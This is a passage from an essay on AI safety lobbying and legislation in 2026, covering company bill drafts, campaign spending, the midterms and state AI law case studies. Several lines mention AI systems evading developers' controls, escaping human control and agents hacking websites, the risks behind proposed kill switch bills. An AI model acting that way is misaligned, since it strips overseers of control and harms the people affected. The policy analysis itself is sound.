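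In 2026 some of the leading developers were asking Congress to act. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, OpenAI emailed several congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". Anthropic had been promoting its own proposals since June, and later showed lawmakers a confidential draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1bn in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would test the models, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

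This makes it harder to tell who influenced a lawmaker. A few years ago, a member of Congress who talked about AI escaping human control had probably picked up the idea from a researcher or campaigner. By late 2026, the idea could just as easily have come from a company's lobbyist.

The details of what lawmakers support are more informative, because companies and campaigns want different laws. Anthropic's draft would override some state AI laws, whereas ARI and its allies ask Congress in their letter to let states go beyond the federal rules, and say that government, not companies, should set safety standards. A group that wants to trace its influence could look for its specific demands in bills and speeches. For example, a peer repeated ControlAI's wording in the Lords.

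### Campaign money and the midterms

Lawmakers also have to think about who will spend money for or against them. In March 2026 Axios reported that super PACs, campaign funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums, were spending record amounts against state candidates who wanted tougher AI rules. Groups that favour regulation spent money too, including Encode AI, which gave to Doug Fiefia's campaign in Utah.

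It is hard to tell from this what effect the money has. Campaign funds target people who are already active on AI, so a link between spending and attention could run in either direction. An attack by a technology-funded campaign might also help a candidate if voters dislike the industry. The greatest effect may be on lawmakers who decide not to mention AI at all, and there is no way to count them.

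Political ambition can also draw lawmakers to AI, since an AI law gives a candidate something to campaign on. Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, two of the nine members of the "Frontier AI Legislators" chat, were running for Congress while they worked on AI safety in their states, though that doesn't make them insincere.

In the November 2026 midterms, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Sanders said that AI had become a major campaign issue nationwide. Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though the industry's campaign groups did poorly and those in favour of AI safety did well. Both may be right, since candidates can campaign heavily on an issue without it changing who wins.

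The change of majority will probably matter more than the campaign spending. Republican leaders decided what reached a vote in 2026, and several Democrats said in September that they would take up AI in 2027 if they won. Congress may well hold more hearings on AI safety in 2027 for this reason alone, so a group that compares the two years to show its own influence will have to account for the change of majority.

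### Four histories of state AI laws

Party politics also affects how lawmakers react to a particular bill. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed state legislators and used hearings, debates and votes to trace how three states passed AI laws between 2019 and 2022. One of their four case studies covers two Illinois bills.

| Bill | Main provision | Academic witnesses | Republican votes |
|---|---|---|---|
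| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to information about software that assesses defendants | At least one | All in favour |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent when AI reviews video job interviews | None in the House committee | Broad support |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race when AI alone selects them for interview | Not given | A small group against |
| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers test their algorithms for discrimination | None | Against |
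| Colorado, 2022 | Pause on new facial recognition for police and schools | Six | Divided |

Idaho's bill covered software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. It originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents argued that the existing bail system was unfair to poor defendants, and that algorithmic bias was only theoretical. The Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. Legislators dropped the bias requirement, kept the public's right to inspect the software's records, and passed the bill unanimously.

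Chaney also had help from an industry that the software threatened. Bail bond insurers lose business if courts release more defendants without bail, and the head of their trade association was central to drafting the bill. These insurers had a much more direct interest in the result than most campaigners do, and probably knew the legislature better.

In Illinois, the 2019 bill, which both parties supported, only required employers to tell applicants about the AI and get their consent. Two years later, legislators considered making some employers report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. A Republican supporter called this "dipping our toe in the water", but other Republicans saw it as a burden on small businesses.

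Colorado's insurance bill divided lawmakers entirely along party lines. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce were among those who opposed it or asked for major changes, while 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. The argument was mainly about racial discrimination, on which the parties already had firm positions. The facial recognition bill a year later imposed stronger rules, but some Republicans voted for it.

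Jacobson and colleagues call one of the tactics in these cases "subsystem shopping", or placing a new issue in whichever policy area offers the best chance of agreement. Chaney presented the Idaho bill as a question about technology and government, not criminal justice. The incidents of 2026 may have given AI safety campaigners a similar opportunity, because lawmakers who dismiss talk of extinction may still worry about AI agents that hack websites.

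The Illinois bills also show how limited easy agreement can be. Both parties accepted a duty to inform people but disagreed once the state asked for more. The same thing seems to have happened in the Senate, where Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar all wanted protection against the worst risks, but the wider talks ran into trouble over how strict the rules should be.

### Did the six academics win Republican votes?

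All six academics who testified on Colorado's facial recognition bill supported it. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that academic witnesses can help bring the parties together. This is plausible, because Republicans and Democrats in their survey gave similar weight to academics' advice on ethical questions. If it is true, AI safety groups should have researchers testify before committees as often as they can.

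But the two Colorado bills differed in many other ways. The insurance bill regulated private companies, while the facial recognition bill mainly restricted public bodies, which Republicans may find easier to accept. Insurers were experienced lobbyists who mostly agreed with each other. The facial recognition bill had only two opposing witnesses, one from an industry association and one from Clearview AI, a young company with little history of lobbying. Even a representative of Colorado's police chiefs favoured a pause on new purchases. With those advantages, the bill might have won Republican votes without any academics.

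Witnesses also did not attend at random, because sponsors invite people who will help and academics may prefer to spend a day on a bill that has a chance of passing. By comparison, Illinois's 2019 bill won support from both parties after a House committee hearing with no witnesses.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law. If academics had testified for ten other AI bills that failed because Republicans opposed them, the study would include none of them, and academic witnesses would look far more effective than they are. A better test would follow every AI bill in several states, including the failures, and compare bills with similar subjects and opponents.

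### Does it help to brief lawmakers before an event?

A briefing that has no visible effect for a year might still determine how an office responds to a later AI incident. A lawmaker who already understands loss of control can respond to a rogue AI agent with a bill instead of only calling it alarming.

The events of September 2026 give this idea some support. After Coxon's warning, members mostly promoted bills they already had. The bills included Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme, the FRONTIER Act from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and a bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to require an emergency "kill switch" in powerful AI systems. Lieu and Obernolte had led the House task force on AI. In Britain, Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill on the day of Coxon's post, so the warning can't have prompted it, though it may have encouraged some of the roughly 70 parliamentarians who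 backed the bill three days later.

Newcomers mostly offered less detailed ideas. Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI. Senator John Kennedy moved faster, planning to introduce a kill switch bill eight days after Coxon's post (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). So a lawmaker with no well-known record on AI safety can produce a bill quickly, perhaps by borrowing from colleagues who have such a record.

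The evidence that outside groups did the preparing is weaker. Lieu, for example, had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI began its campaign. Companies had also prepared. Anthropic had its policy framework ready by June, and OpenAI contacted congressional offices within a day.

Having a bill ready did not get it passed either. By late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, opposed new restrictions, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Preparation probably matters most when the people who control the agenda are willing to act, or at least to let others act.

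ControlAI could check whether its briefings helped, because Coxon did not time his resignation around them. It could compare congressional offices that it briefed in the two months before 8 September with offices that had already booked a first meeting for later in the autumn. Before the warning, both groups had agreed to a meeting, so they should be fairly similar. If the briefed offices responded with more specific proposals, that would be some of the best evidence yet that preparation works. With 30 offices in each group, though, the margin of error could be as much as 25 percentage points.

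Lieu and Representative Bill Foster want House Democrats to create a select committee on AI in the next Congress, with the power to demand documents and testimony. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supports the idea, saying it would be "a waste" for their own staff to study AI in depth when the committee could do it for them. If many members agree, outside groups may do better to focus on the committee's members and staff than to offer a briefing to every House office.
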